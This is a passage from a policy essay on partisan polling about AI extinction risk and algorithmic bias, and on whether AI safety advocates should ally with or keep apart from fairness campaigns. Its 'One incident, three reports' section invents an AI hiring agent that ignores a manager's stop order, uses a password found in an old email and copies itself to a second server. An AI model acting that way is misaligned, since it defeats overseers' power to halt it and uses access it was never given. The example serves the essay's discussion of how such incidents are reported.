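The overall figures show why that would be a mistake. In April 2025, 56% of all respondents saw a threat to humanity's future, while in October 2026 only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Fear of AI probably didn't fall by 23 points during a period when the heads of AI companies began asking for a slowdown, and the two questions were different. Someone who expects AI to spread lies widely and put half the country out of work can say that it threatens humanity's future without expecting it to kill anyone.

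The gap between the parties also depends on how a question is worded, even when opinions stay the same. The British firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for *Politico* from September 13 to 15, 2026, and sorted them by their 2024 presidential vote. *Poll* (2026), published by the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reports the results. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding those who saw a "significant" risk brings the totals to 43% on the left and 34% on the right. Adding those who saw a "moderate" risk brings them to 72% and 61%. A pollster who had offered only one of these cutoffs would have found a gap of 0, 9 or 11 points among the same people.

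Eichen and colleagues also reported that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, and that party made no significant difference after controlling for other traits. The second finding is limited evidence that the parties agree, because ideology was one of those traits. Most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties. Pew's figures suggest that opinion has been shifting along ideological lines.

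### Speed and human control

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on what they want from it. In an autumn 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control, including most supporters of each party (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). Protecting workers was about as popular. Republicans and Democrats differed more on economic growth and competition with China, which Republicans rated higher, and on the environment, which mattered more to Democrats.

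This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to keep loss of control out of party politics, but agreement here is easy to get. Nobody campaigns for AI to escape human control, and even David Sacks could agree that control is important. Support for slowing AI down is a harder test because it involves a tradeoff. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In the Public First poll, 58% on the left and 44% on the right wanted to pause development.

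The difference on speed may be new. In a poll that YouGov (2026) ran for the *Economist* between May 29 and June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. If the two polls are comparable, Republicans moved by about 15 points over the summer and Democrats by hardly any, as one would expect if Trump's posts had influenced his supporters. But the pollsters used different samples and worded their questions differently. In a Fox News poll in late 2025, Democrats and liberals were already more likely to support a slower pace, although majorities of every group wanted caution. The same pollster would have to repeat the same question to show whether the president changed anybody's mind.

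### Biased software

Far fewer pollsters have compared the parties' views on AI discrimination, and groups that favor regulation paid for some of those polls. Fairclough (2024), in *Voters Want AI Companies to Prevent Their Products From Being Discriminatory*, reports a survey of 1,227 likely voters by the progressive organization Data for Progress. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, surveyed 1,000 adults for *New Poll Shows Overwhelming Support for Policies Preventing AI Discrimination and Bias* (2026) and used the results to press a Democratic commission on AI for legislation. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, is the most careful of the three.

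| Source and date | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairclough, March 2024 | Concerned that AI makes discriminatory predictions | 77% | 76% |
| Fairclough, March 2024 | Companies should have to show that their products don't discriminate | 83% | 74% |
| Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025 | Favor tests before use, including tests for bias | 81% | 84% |
| Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025 | Favor audits of systems in use, including for bias | 78% | 82% |
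| The Leadership Conference, May 2026 | Companies should have to prove that their systems don't discriminate | 81% | 72% |
| The Leadership Conference, May 2026 | Prevent uses that would discriminate | 82% | 66% |
| The Leadership Conference, May 2026 | Test for racial and gender bias before use | 74% | 62% |

Large majorities of Republicans took the anti-discrimination side every time. The 2024 and 2026 surveys both included, in similar words, the demand that companies show or prove that their systems don't discriminate, and the gap between the parties was nine points in both years. This is weak evidence because the samples differed, but it gives no sign that two years of attacks on "woke AI" had turned Republican voters against the idea.

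Unlike the other pollsters, the Maryland researchers showed people five arguments for the proposal and five against, and asked how convincing each one was, before asking whether they supported tests. The argument about bias described a bank's loan software that turned down racial minorities, older people and women more often than human loan officers would. This is close to a complaint about disparate impact, but 77% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats found it convincing.

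But the argument about bias was the least convincing of the five in both parties. Between 83% and 86% of Republicans accepted each of the other four, which were about preventing harm in advance, reckless companies, people wrongly accused of fraud, and insurers using AI to reject claims. The most convincing argument against the tests in both parties was that federal officials would introduce their own liberal or conservative bias into them. It persuaded 73% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats. At least half of the Republicans must therefore have found both arguments about bias convincing. A campaign that led with bias would be using its weakest argument and inviting the strongest reply, though neither was decisive here, as 84% of Republicans ended up in favor of the tests.

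That final figure is limited too, because the tests covered bias, privacy, security and compliance with existing law in one package. No respondent saw a version that omitted bias, so support might have been even higher without it. Respondents also tended to support whatever was proposed, and every proposal about AI programs or deepfakes won between 74% and 80% overall.

"Bias" may also mean different things to different respondents. A commentator in The Hill's *Majority of voters don't want government to make decisions using AI* said that people on the left mostly fear discrimination by identity, while people on the right fear discrimination by viewpoint. The Maryland survey and the Leadership Conference named race and gender, which limits the confusion. But none of these pollsters asked about the two questions on which Colorado's law failed: whether a company should be liable for a neutral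 rule that burdens one group more, and whether it may adjust scores by group to even out the results.

### Filtering chatbots in Germany and the United States

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed people in the United States and Germany, with 1,800 participants in the German half. The Americans rated safety and reducing bias almost equally important in an AI service. Comparing the two countries helps identify what is peculiar to American politics. The safety question was about harmful content, so the results don't directly show what people think about loss of control.

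Germans rated safety at 5.29 out of 7 but reducing bias at 4.75, about 0.8 points below the American rating for reducing bias. This suggests that reducing bias had more support among Americans in March 2024 than among Germans, despite the American dispute over diversity.

The researchers compared Democrats with all other Americans, and Green Party supporters with all other Germans. Like the Democrats, the Greens put more weight on every kind of filtering. The link between party and support for reducing bias was stronger in Germany. However, the comparison somewhat understates the partisan divide in the United States relative to Germany, because the Greens were only 15% of the German sample, and a small party with a distinct outlook usually differs more from everyone else than a party supported by nearly half of the participants. The German result does show that concern about bias can be more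 common on the left in a country without Trump or a fight over DEI.

Some of the results go against the stereotypes. People who cared more about free speech were slightly more favorable to filtering for safety and for bias, although in research on social media they usually oppose it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people don't regard a chatbot's output as somebody's speech. With party and other traits held constant, conservatism was more strongly associated with support for promoting "positive societal values" in the United States than in Germany. American conservatives may have read their own values into that phrase, since the controversy over Google's Gemini pictures had not yet permanently linked it to the left.

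### Whether the link with fairness caused the gaps

These polls can't show that Republicans worry less about extinction because they associate that risk with campaigns against discrimination. The pollsters didn't ask about that association, and several other causes would produce the same figures. Republicans may trust a Republican administration to deal with AI, dislike regulation in general, or believe Trump when he says there is nothing to fear. Democrats may have grown more worried because technology executives now appear with Trump at the White House. Pew's figures suggest that the change among Democrats needs explaining at least as much as the change among Republicans, since Democratic concern rose by five points over the latest year while Republican concern fell by only one.

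The polls are evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which concern about discrimination is so unpopular on the right that anything associated with it becomes unpopular too. At least two-thirds of Republicans wanted to prevent discriminatory uses of AI and make companies prove that their systems were fair, whereas only 44% of voters on the right wanted a pause. These figures suggest that linking the two would do more harm to support for fairness rules than to support for a pause. A subtler version of the theory could still be true, because Republicans might favor fair software but dislike the activists, professors and officials who talk about it most, and a question about policy would not measure that dislike.

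An experiment could test whether associating AI risk with algorithmic discrimination makes Republicans less concerned about AI risk. Researchers would show a random half of a Republican sample a warning about losing control of AI, and show the other half the same warning from the same speaker with an added paragraph on biased hiring software. If the longer version left people less worried or less willing to support a law, the association would be doing harm. Varying the speaker as well would show whether the paragraph or the speaker mattered more.

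### The November 2026 elections

Polls taken around the midterm elections mostly concern data centers. Voters sided with opponents of data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and the Democrats took control of Congress. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) connects the two results. In a survey of 1,000 adults that August, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed data centers in their communities. Among all opponents, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House of Representatives and 25% for a Republican. Opposition was still associated with voting Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic traits. However, some people who had soured on Trump for other reasons may have turned against data centers because he was praising them.

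It is unclear how much any of this mattered to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters called data centers a major factor, and that most Republicans opposed having one nearby but voted Republican anyway. In a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, only 1% said AI had driven their vote, which put it last on the list (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). These findings are compatible because a voter can care about many things and still have only one main reason for their vote. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people named AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

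Extinction and discrimination hardly came up in any of this. Asked in August to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, while 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its makers. Worry about AI's effect on the environment had grown over the previous year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Advocates who count these voters as allies against uncontrollable AI may find that many of them would be satisfied by practical changes, such as quieter cooling systems.

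Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small lead on AI in a September poll by the *New York Times* and Siena. In the ABC poll a month later, Democrats led by 26% to 19%, and 49% trusted neither party. AP-NORC found that only about half of people who identify with a party thought their own side was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten said neither was.

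## The case for keeping AI risk apart from other causes

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI, so people who want rules against extinction risk can still hope to gain support from both. Some of them think they can do this only if they stay away from other political causes, including the campaign against algorithmic discrimination.

The forum essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* illustrates the argument with an invented astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but between appearances she posts constantly about zoning reform. Even if her views on zoning are correct, people will wonder how real the threat can be if she has attention to spare, and the asteroid will start to look like one more political cause.

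The essay argues that advocates should take only "load-bearing" political positions, meaning those they can't avoid if they want to prevent extinction or the loss of human control. They can't avoid politics altogether, because they want governments to regulate computing power and sign treaties. The essay calls opinions on housing, immigration, feminism or the Middle East "hobby politics", and argues that a person who voices them uses up credibility that the whole movement shares.

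The essay does not discuss discrimination by AI, and the astronomer comparison fits it poorly. Zoning is unrelated to asteroids, whereas one company may sell both biased hiring software and an AI agent that it can't control. A closer comparison would be an engineer who warns that a dam may burst and also that its owner overcharges poor customers. Nobody would find it strange that she mentions both, but the owner's friends in the legislature could dismiss her warning about the dam as part of a grudge over bills.

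Some supporters of separation recommend that AI safety groups stay neutral toward AI ethics. The groups would not present themselves as part of the AI ethics movement, but they would not attack it or compete with it for attention either. Max Tegmark's remark that extinction would make other issues irrelevant went against this advice.

Spelled out, the argument for separation has five premises:

1. Rules strong enough to prevent an AI catastrophe need support from both parties.
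2. Americans see the campaign against algorithmic discrimination as left-wing.
3. If the same people or bills take up both concerns, AI risk comes to look left-wing too.
4. Advocates can prevent this by keeping their distance.
5. They gain more from the distance than they lose.

### Whether one party would be enough

One party can sometimes pass a major law on a polarized issue. In 2022 Democrats enacted the largest climate law in American history without any Republican votes in Congress. California and New York, where Democrats control the legislature, already have laws on catastrophic risks from AI. Someone who considers those laws nearly sufficient has little reason to worry about what Republicans think.

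But a law that one party passes alone is vulnerable when the other takes power. Republicans cut back many of the climate law's tax credits in 2025, once they controlled the White House and Congress. Congress might also have frozen the states' AI laws that summer if Republican senators had not voted with Democrats to strike the proposal. Repealing an AI safety law could do more lasting harm than cutting a tax credit, because a later Congress could restore the law but could not undo a catastrophe that happened in the meantime.

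Polarization would also do more damage if survival requires more government action, because support from both parties would then matter more. Even on guns, many people in both parties support some limits, such as keeping firearms from people under restraining orders for domestic violence. A duty to report AI accidents might likewise survive a partisan fight. A treaty to halt the most dangerous research probably would not, because it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

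### How left-wing fairness is

Most Republicans tell pollsters they want fair software, so the campaign against algorithmic discrimination is left-wing mainly where it calls for adjusting results by group or for liability for unequal outcomes.

A party's reputation can also differ from its voters' views. A reader who replied to *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* pointed out that almost half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favor action on climate change. The reader thought people who treat regulation as a left-wing idea rely too heavily on recent headlines.

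This objection applies more to voters than to politicians. A Republican senator has to think about donors, party leaders and primary opponents as well as the average supporter, so an advocate who needs senators' support can't rely on polls alone.

### Climate change and who delivered the warning

Supporters of separation most often point to climate change. According to the essay, campaigners had the most universal message imaginable, saving the planet for our children, and the issue still became partisan. The essay gives three reasons: industries with money at stake spent decades labeling the cause left-wing, the remedies resembled things the left already wanted, and activists took up so many other causes that skeptical Republicans saw them all as a package. Activists had the most control over the third, but the essay offers no evidence that it was the decisive factor.

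Political scientists have focused on who delivered the warnings about climate change. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, used nearly 200 opinion polls to measure climate skepticism quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986. They used software to search news coverage for possible causes. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans.

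Timing alone can't establish a cause, because Democrats might speak up about climate just when an industry starts a campaign against a bill. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment with party cues on 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They argue that Democrats' warnings produced a backlash that made Republicans more skeptical. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that often criticizes mainstream environmentalists, similarly argues that Republicans heard about the danger of climate change overwhelmingly from politicians they opposed.

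*Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains that partisan cues are powerful because people use them as shortcuts to save effort, especially on subjects where public understanding lags far behind the science. Few voters can judge for themselves whether an AI agent might escape its operators, so they have at least as much reason to rely on shortcuts on AI risk.

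Not every belief follows party leaders, though. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. This may be because people settle their views on evolution early, at home or in church. Hardly anyone grew up with a view on AI agents, so opinions about them will probably form more like opinions about climate change.

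This research supports the general fear that AI risk could become a Democratic issue. It gives much less support to the advice to avoid talking about discrimination, because the researchers studied which politicians spoke, not which other causes they mentioned. An AI safety group that relied on Democratic senators to spread its message would repeat the climate pattern even if it never mentioned discrimination, while a Republican senator who complained about biased hiring software and runaway AI agents in the same speech might avoid it.

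The climate evidence therefore fits better with another of the essay's recommendations, to deliberately recruit champions in both parties. In the comments below it, the author names Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ron DeSantis as Republicans who are seriously worried about AI.

### Adding race to policies that are not about race

A 2021 experiment by the Yale political scientists Micah English and Joshua Kalla comes closer to testing what happens when advocates link two causes. They showed 5,089 people progressive policies. Slow Boring's *If you want to talk about racism, talk about racism* lists six: a $15 minimum wage, forgiveness of $50,000 in student debt, looser zoning rules, the Green New Deal, Medicare for All, and marijuana reform.

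Some participants read a neutral description of a policy. Others read that it would reduce economic inequality (the class argument), racial inequality (the race argument), or both. English and Kalla used Democratic politicians' actual rhetoric for these arguments, according to History News Network's *Does Racial Justice Depend on Avoiding White Backlash?*. Participants then rated their support on a seven-point scale.

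Semrau's *A new study involving 5,089 participants finds that anti-racism does not hurt* reports that the class argument raised support by 0.09 points compared with the neutral description. Jabberwocking's *Should Democrats Emphasize Racial Justice?* quotes the paper's more intuitive version of the result, which is that the share of people who supported a policy rose by 2.1 percentage points. Neither the race argument nor the combined one had a detectable effect.

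Teixeira (2021), in *The Negative Payoff to Racial Framing of Policy Issues*, concluded from these numbers that racial framing reduces support and that Democrats should stop using it. Semrau replied that almost everybody had misread the study. English and Kalla themselves wrote that racial framing "generally decreases support". That is hard to reconcile with their finding of no detectable difference between the racial framing and the neutral description. Their statement makes more sense as a comparison with the class argument, which was less persuasive when they added race to it.

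For AI safety, the result for Republicans matters most, because the purpose of separation is to keep their support. Among Republicans, the combined argument lowered support, while the class argument alone made no detectable difference. Among Democrats, both arguments raised support. Independents showed no clear response. The Republican result is the study's best evidence for separation, and it was reported by Semrau, who was arguing against the popular reading. But splitting a sample by party and by argument makes a chance result more likely, and the average effects in the study were small.

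The effect also varied by issue. Brock-Petroshius and Gilens (2025), in *Race- and Class-Based Messaging and Anti-Carceral Policy Support*, point out that adding race lowered support for Medicare for All and for affordable housing in better-off neighborhoods, but not for a higher minimum wage. They suggest that people may accept an argument about race when they already think race is relevant to the policy. This might also explain why a combined message worked in their own experiment on jails and policing.

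Presenting one cause as a reason for the other may be risky. Slow Boring stresses that English and Kalla tested whether politicians should bring race into policies that are not about race on their face, not whether they should talk about racism. A campaigner who promoted an off switch for AI agents as a racial justice measure would be bringing race into such a policy. The experiment offers little evidence about what would happen if the same campaigner gave a separate talk about unfair hiring software.

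There are other reasons not to apply the numbers directly. Many participants must already have had opinions about Medicare or the minimum wage. Most people know less about AI agents, so an added argument could sway them more. Participants also read one short text, while an issue acquires its political reputation over years. Finally, some complaints about biased AI come from conservatives, who say that chatbots lean left. Mentioning that complaint might attract Republicans to a bill rather than drive them away, and English and Kalla tested nothing comparable.

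### Counting the votes

Linking a bill on AI risk to fairness can help or hurt it, depending on where its supporters need votes. Suppose a bill in Congress would make AI companies prove they can shut down their agents. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and 45 Democrats and 20 Republicans support this one.

The bill's sponsors then add a section on algorithmic discrimination. Two more Democrats, who had complained that the bill did nothing for people AI already harms, now support it. Twelve Republicans withdraw their support because they expect a primary opponent to call it a "woke AI" bill.

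Now suppose that a state senate with 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans considers a similar bill, which needs 21 votes. Several Democrats find it too remote from their constituents' problems. The section on discrimination wins over five of them and drives away all three Republican supporters. All of these numbers are invented:

| | U.S. Senate, control only | U.S. Senate, with fairness | State senate, control only | State senate, with fairness |
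|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 45 | 47 | 17 | 22 |
| Republicans | 20 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 65 | 55 | 20 | 22 |
| Needed | 60 | 60 | 21 | 21 |
| Result | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

In the U.S. Senate, the bill starts with five votes to spare and gains two, so it could survive the loss of seven Republicans but not twelve. In the state senate, the sponsors can ignore Republicans as long as they gain enough Democrats.

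The state example is plausible. People who work in Democratic politics told Slow Boring's author that racial framing had helped one proposal gain ground with Black members of Congress and made activists more enthusiastic. Connecticut, where Democrats control the legislature, put both concerns into one law in 2026, though nobody has shown that it needed both to pass.

Whether the federal bill could pass with the fairness section depends on how many Republicans would withdraw their support over it, and nobody has measured that. English and Kalla's small effects on the public are at most weak evidence that few would, because senators are not a random sample of voters and a single post from a party leader could sway a dozen of them at once. Even without the fairness section, the bill might fail if the president vetoed it, since 65 votes is short of the 67 that the full Senate would need to override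 a veto.

The sponsors of a state bill also have to consider legal challenges after it passes. A law that passes with only Democratic support because it includes duties to prevent discrimination may attract a federal lawsuit, as Colorado's did.

### What distance cannot prevent, and what it costs

Keeping away from campaigns against discrimination blocks only one of the ways AI risk can acquire a left-wing reputation, as Trump's posts and the White House's opposition to Utah's bill showed. The essay partly concedes this by describing bipartisanship as an unstable state that hostile actors will try to upset. It argues that advocates should at least avoid giving those actors material to use against them. This is easier to defend than the stronger claim that distance will prevent the association.

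The gain in credibility for advocates is also uncertain. A reader of the essay tested the astronomer story against the example of Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, who posts about climate change almost daily and about many other subjects. The reader never doubted that Stallman took climate change seriously, so having several causes doesn't always make a person look insincere. The essay's author replied that every unrelated opinion still pushes away some people who disagree with it, without helping the main cause.

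Advocates have to weigh this gain against the allies they might lose. Civil rights groups have members, lawyers and long experience of getting laws passed, and they may not use these to help people who avoid appearing beside them. Another reader thought the damage had already happened. The reader argued that people who feared AI but were "allergic to the left" took jobs at AI companies, which then raced against each other, and that these people would have learned to distrust the profit motive if they had joined left-wing politics instead. The author answered that most employees of these companies are apolitical, and that many on the left think AI doesn't work and so reject the central premise of AI safety. Neither offered figures, and the author's description of the left looks dated now that Democratic voters worry about extinction more than Republicans do.

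A third reader objected that many people in AI safety trace all these problems to one cause, such as the failure of companies and countries to coordinate. If competition pushes a company to release both biased software and an uncontrolled agent too early, a rule about agents would not remove that pressure. This is a good reason to study the problems together but a weaker reason to address them in one bill, because legislators often agree on a remedy even when they disagree about why the problem arose.

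Keeping AI risk apart from other causes could also go too far by the essay's own standard. If open bigotry in a model's answers can be an early sign of wider misalignment, as the experiment with insecure code suggests, then testing for it may be a necessary part of AI safety work. An AI safety laboratory that skipped such tests to avoid looking left-wing would lose possible evidence of misalignment.

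### What separation asks of people

The essay proposes that AI safety organizations should make no endorsements, except perhaps on AI safety, and hold no official opinions on anything else. It also proposes that individuals keep their other causes private, and that people in more public roles do so more strictly. This may be a minor annoyance for a spokesperson who cares about housing, but it is harder on someone who has faced discrimination and would have to stay quiet about it. An organization that enforces the rule strictly may therefore lose such people or never hire them.

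Campaigners who stay neutral also need an answer for when a legislator or reporter asks about discrimination, as one eventually will. They might say that hiring software should not mark women down, that other organizations work on the problem, and that this bill deals with agents that nobody can switch off. That answer is honest and short. Refusing to answer would look evasive, and calling the question a distraction would restart the old quarrel.

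A journalist, by contrast, has no obligation to build a bipartisan coalition for AI safety, so she can't leave out a fact because it might put off Republicans. Her reason to keep two problems distinct is that they may have different causes and remedies.

### One incident, three reports

In an invented example, a retail chain gives an AI agent the job of filling warehouse positions by Friday. The agent invites 30% of male applicants to an interview but only 18% of equally qualified women, largely because it deducts points for gaps in employment. A manager notices and orders it to stop. The agent finds a password in an old email, copies itself to another of the company's servers, and sends out invitations for six more hours. Investigators find no sign that it was trying to keep women out. From its records, it appears to have treated the order as an obstacle to meeting the deadline.

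A writer who merges the two concerns might produce this:

> A sexist AI escaped its bosses so that it could go on rejecting women. The case proves that biased AI and runaway AI are the same threat, and Congress must deal with both in one law.

A writer who separates them might produce this:

> An AI agent hiring for a retail chain kept working for six hours after a manager told it to stop, and used a password from an old email to copy itself to a second server. The manager had stepped in because the agent was inviting 30% of male applicants to interviews but only 18% of equally qualified women. The difference arose mostly because the agent deducted points for gaps in employment. Investigators found no sign that it kept working in order to exclude women. The company has dropped the deduction and is changing how it stores passwords.

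And a writer who leaves out the bias might produce this:

> An AI agent hiring for a retail chain kept working for six hours after a manager told it to stop because of a problem with its results. It used a password from an old email to copy itself to a second server. The company is changing how it stores passwords.

The merged report is the least accurate. It attributes to the agent a motive that the investigators looked for and did not find, and it treats two faults as one. The agent would still have copied itself if the deduction had been dropped, and securing the password would not have got any woman an interview. The report might please readers who already worry about both problems, but it gives a conservative who would have found the escape alarming an easy reason to dismiss it, because the first thing he learns is that someone is calling software sexist.

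The report that omits the bias contains only true sentences and might alarm the widest audience. But "a problem with its results" leaves out why the manager acted and what happened to the women who applied, so a reader would probably picture a technical glitch. If another reporter then published the interview rates, the story would be that AI safety advocates had covered up discrimination, and people on the left would have good reason to distrust their next report.

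The separated report is the best of the three for a news outlet. It gives the rates and the rule behind them without using the word "discrimination", so readers who disagree about unequal outcomes can each apply their own standard. Some readers on the left may find that too timid, and some on the right may still stop reading at the sentence about women. Nobody has tested the three versions on readers, so any claim about their effect is a guess, though the judgment about accuracy doesn't depend on such a test.

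A campaigner testifying on a bill about shutting down agents could reasonably use a shorter version that says little about the interviews, provided she links to the full account and answers questions about it. Her listeners know she has come to discuss one subject, whereas a newspaper's readers expect the main facts of what happened.

### Whether silence takes a side

Critics of separation can reply that leaving out discrimination is itself a political choice. If advocates stay silent about a subject because Republicans dislike it, they let one party decide what they may mention, and the silence harms people who lose jobs or loans to biased software.

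Democrats have had a similar argument about climate change. Inside Climate News' *Are ‘Climate Hushers’ Lurking in the Democratic Party?* reports that in January 2026 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island urged his party to ignore calls to stop talking about climate change. Those who want to talk more about the cost of living deny that this amounts to "climate hushing". The two sides disagree partly about whether giving a subject less emphasis is the same as silence.

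A cancer charity doesn't insult heart patients by raising money only for cancer research. But if it published a drug trial and left out that the drug worked badly in women, it would deserve criticism, because that finding belonged in the report. Similarly, a group may campaign only on loss of control of AI, but a report on the hiring agent is open to criticism if it hides why the manager stopped the agent. A government body has less freedom than a charity to narrow its interests, since the public may have no other body to rely on. When Britain's AI institute announced that it would no longer focus on bias, it changed the work the state would do as well as how officials talked.

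The charge is also fair against an AI safety group that lobbies to remove anti-discrimination duties from someone else's bill. The group may be right about the votes, but it is still asking other people to give up legal protection. It should say so openly, and it can no longer call itself neutral.

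## The case for alliances with the left, the right or both

Sticking to one subject doesn't bring an AI safety group members or votes, though it may make the group fewer enemies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew at most a couple of hundred people. It also cites a 2025 Seismic poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. People who want rules on extinction risk therefore need help from people who care more about something else, and they could look for it on the left, the right or both sides separately.

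### What the left has to offer

Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, is the most prominent politician on the left to take up extinction risk. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. But Sanders's usual argument about AI starts with distrust of the people who own it. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, a column for Fox News, he wrote that "AI oligarchs" want to replace workers altogether. Someone who already thinks that a few executives are risking other people's jobs doesn't need much persuading that they would risk people's lives too.

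Alex McCoy makes the strategic case for alliances. He recruits on the left for Humans First, the group that The Dossier accused of infiltrating the right. McCoy describes job losses, surveillance and data centers as "symptoms" of unaccountable billionaires gathering enormous power. He argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money unless it allies with organized groups that can lend it their power. Unions are the obvious candidates. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported that the leaders of many of the country's biggest unions appeared with Sanders in April 2026 to denounce the same billionaires.

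McCoy also thinks that a movement should put the people AI already harms at its center, because they will fight hardest. Transformer's examples include graduates who can't find work, women humiliated by sexual deepfakes, and content moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Few such people work in AI safety. Akshyae Singh, who trains video creators to explain AI risk and grew up in India, doubts that a field without people like him will find solutions that benefit him. Nobody has numbers showing that a more diverse movement could get a law passed more easily.

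Some people go further and claim that avoiding the left has already badly harmed AI safety. In the replies to the astronomer essay, one version of this claim was that people "allergic to the left" went to work for the companies. Another version is that the field worries too little about who would command an obedient AI. On this view, AI will probably make a few people dictators before it kills everyone, and laws that restrict powerful AI to a handful of approved companies bring such a dictatorship closer. Allies on the left might have raised this concern sooner, but it is an argument for better laws that a libertarian could make just as well.

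### The doubters

The strongest objection to an alliance with the left is that many people on the left don't believe AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* gives the examples of *The Nation*, which compared a chatbot's knowledge to a calculator's, and the writer Cory Doctorow, who called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". The article traces this view to the linguist Emily Bender, who wrote the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper with Timnit Gebru and others. Bender argues that meaning is the connection between words and the things they describe, and that a language model cannot in principle make this connection because it learns only from the form of words.

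The words "in principle" imply that no improvement in a model's abilities would count against the argument. The argument is about what understanding is, and it has little bearing on what software can do. For example, agents were able to break into Hugging Face regardless of whether they understood anything.

People who think AI is a confidence trick will want to expose it, and have no reason to demand an off switch. In autumn 2025, the magazine *n+1* predicted that the bubble would burst and progress would stall. Within weeks, companies had released three much more capable models. After Sanders hosted a panel with Max Tegmark on the existential threat of AI, Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted an episode of their podcast to criticizing him for it, titled *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*.

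The objection is much stronger against left-wing writers and academics than against left-wing politicians and voters, as Transformer's article concedes. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, told Transformer that constituents came to him worried about what AI could do, not to dismiss it. Catherine Bracy, who runs the advocacy group TechEquity, accepted part of the criticism and wrote in *The Critics are Right* that progressives risk losing the political battle over AI and need to agree on a consistent message. The October poll showed that Democratic voters are now more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction.

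Several of the best-known doubters, including Bender and Gebru, are leading figures in AI ethics. Sanders and the unions, who take AI's power seriously, talk mostly about jobs and wealth. An AI safety group could therefore work with a large part of the left without discussing discrimination, and the researchers who do discuss it would probably be the hardest to win over. Advice for or against "joining the left" often treats these two groups as one.

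Politicians on the left may also redirect the movement's energy to other goals. In the spring of 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released a bill to halt data center construction. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* remarked that this populism wasn't working out quite as AI safety people might have hoped. In August, Axios asked likely presidential candidates about Sanders' idea of halting the technology itself (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her data center bill and declined to comment on the rest. Representative Ro Khanna favored a pause on construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. A company that can't build in Michigan can build in Texas, so a pause like Khanna's would do very little to keep AI under control.

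The commentator Anton Leicht expects this to happen to any popular movement against AI. He fears that AI safety will become an "omnicause" that takes in everybody's grievances, and that extinction risk will then drop out of whatever bill Congress passes. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate anyway, and will write the law for whichever groups turn up. Both could be right, in which case AI safety groups need to find allies and know beforehand which clause they won't give up.

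### Conservative reasons to restrain AI

A conservative can want limits on AI without adopting any of Sanders's arguments. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, published in September 2026, argues that people who want to preserve their institutions and way of life should be wary of a technology that threatens to change both at once. It lists Bannon, Hawley, DeSantis and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson among the skeptics on the right.

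Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* divides the right's worries about AI into material ones (water, electricity and jobs) and spiritual ones. The spiritual worries are whether superintelligence would be a god or an antichrist, whether today's chatbots are a corrupting influence, and whether their values should be "woke". Bannon told the magazine that AI is the central issue of our time and that its makers are "summoning the demon". He also asked, much as Sanders has, whether technology executives or the American people decide the country's direction.

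Religious and family organizations object that companies offer children a machine in place of a friend or counselor. This has already led to some cooperation. In March 2026 DeSantis, then the Republican governor of Florida, directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The institute is known for warning about extinction, but this work is only loosely related to loss of control.

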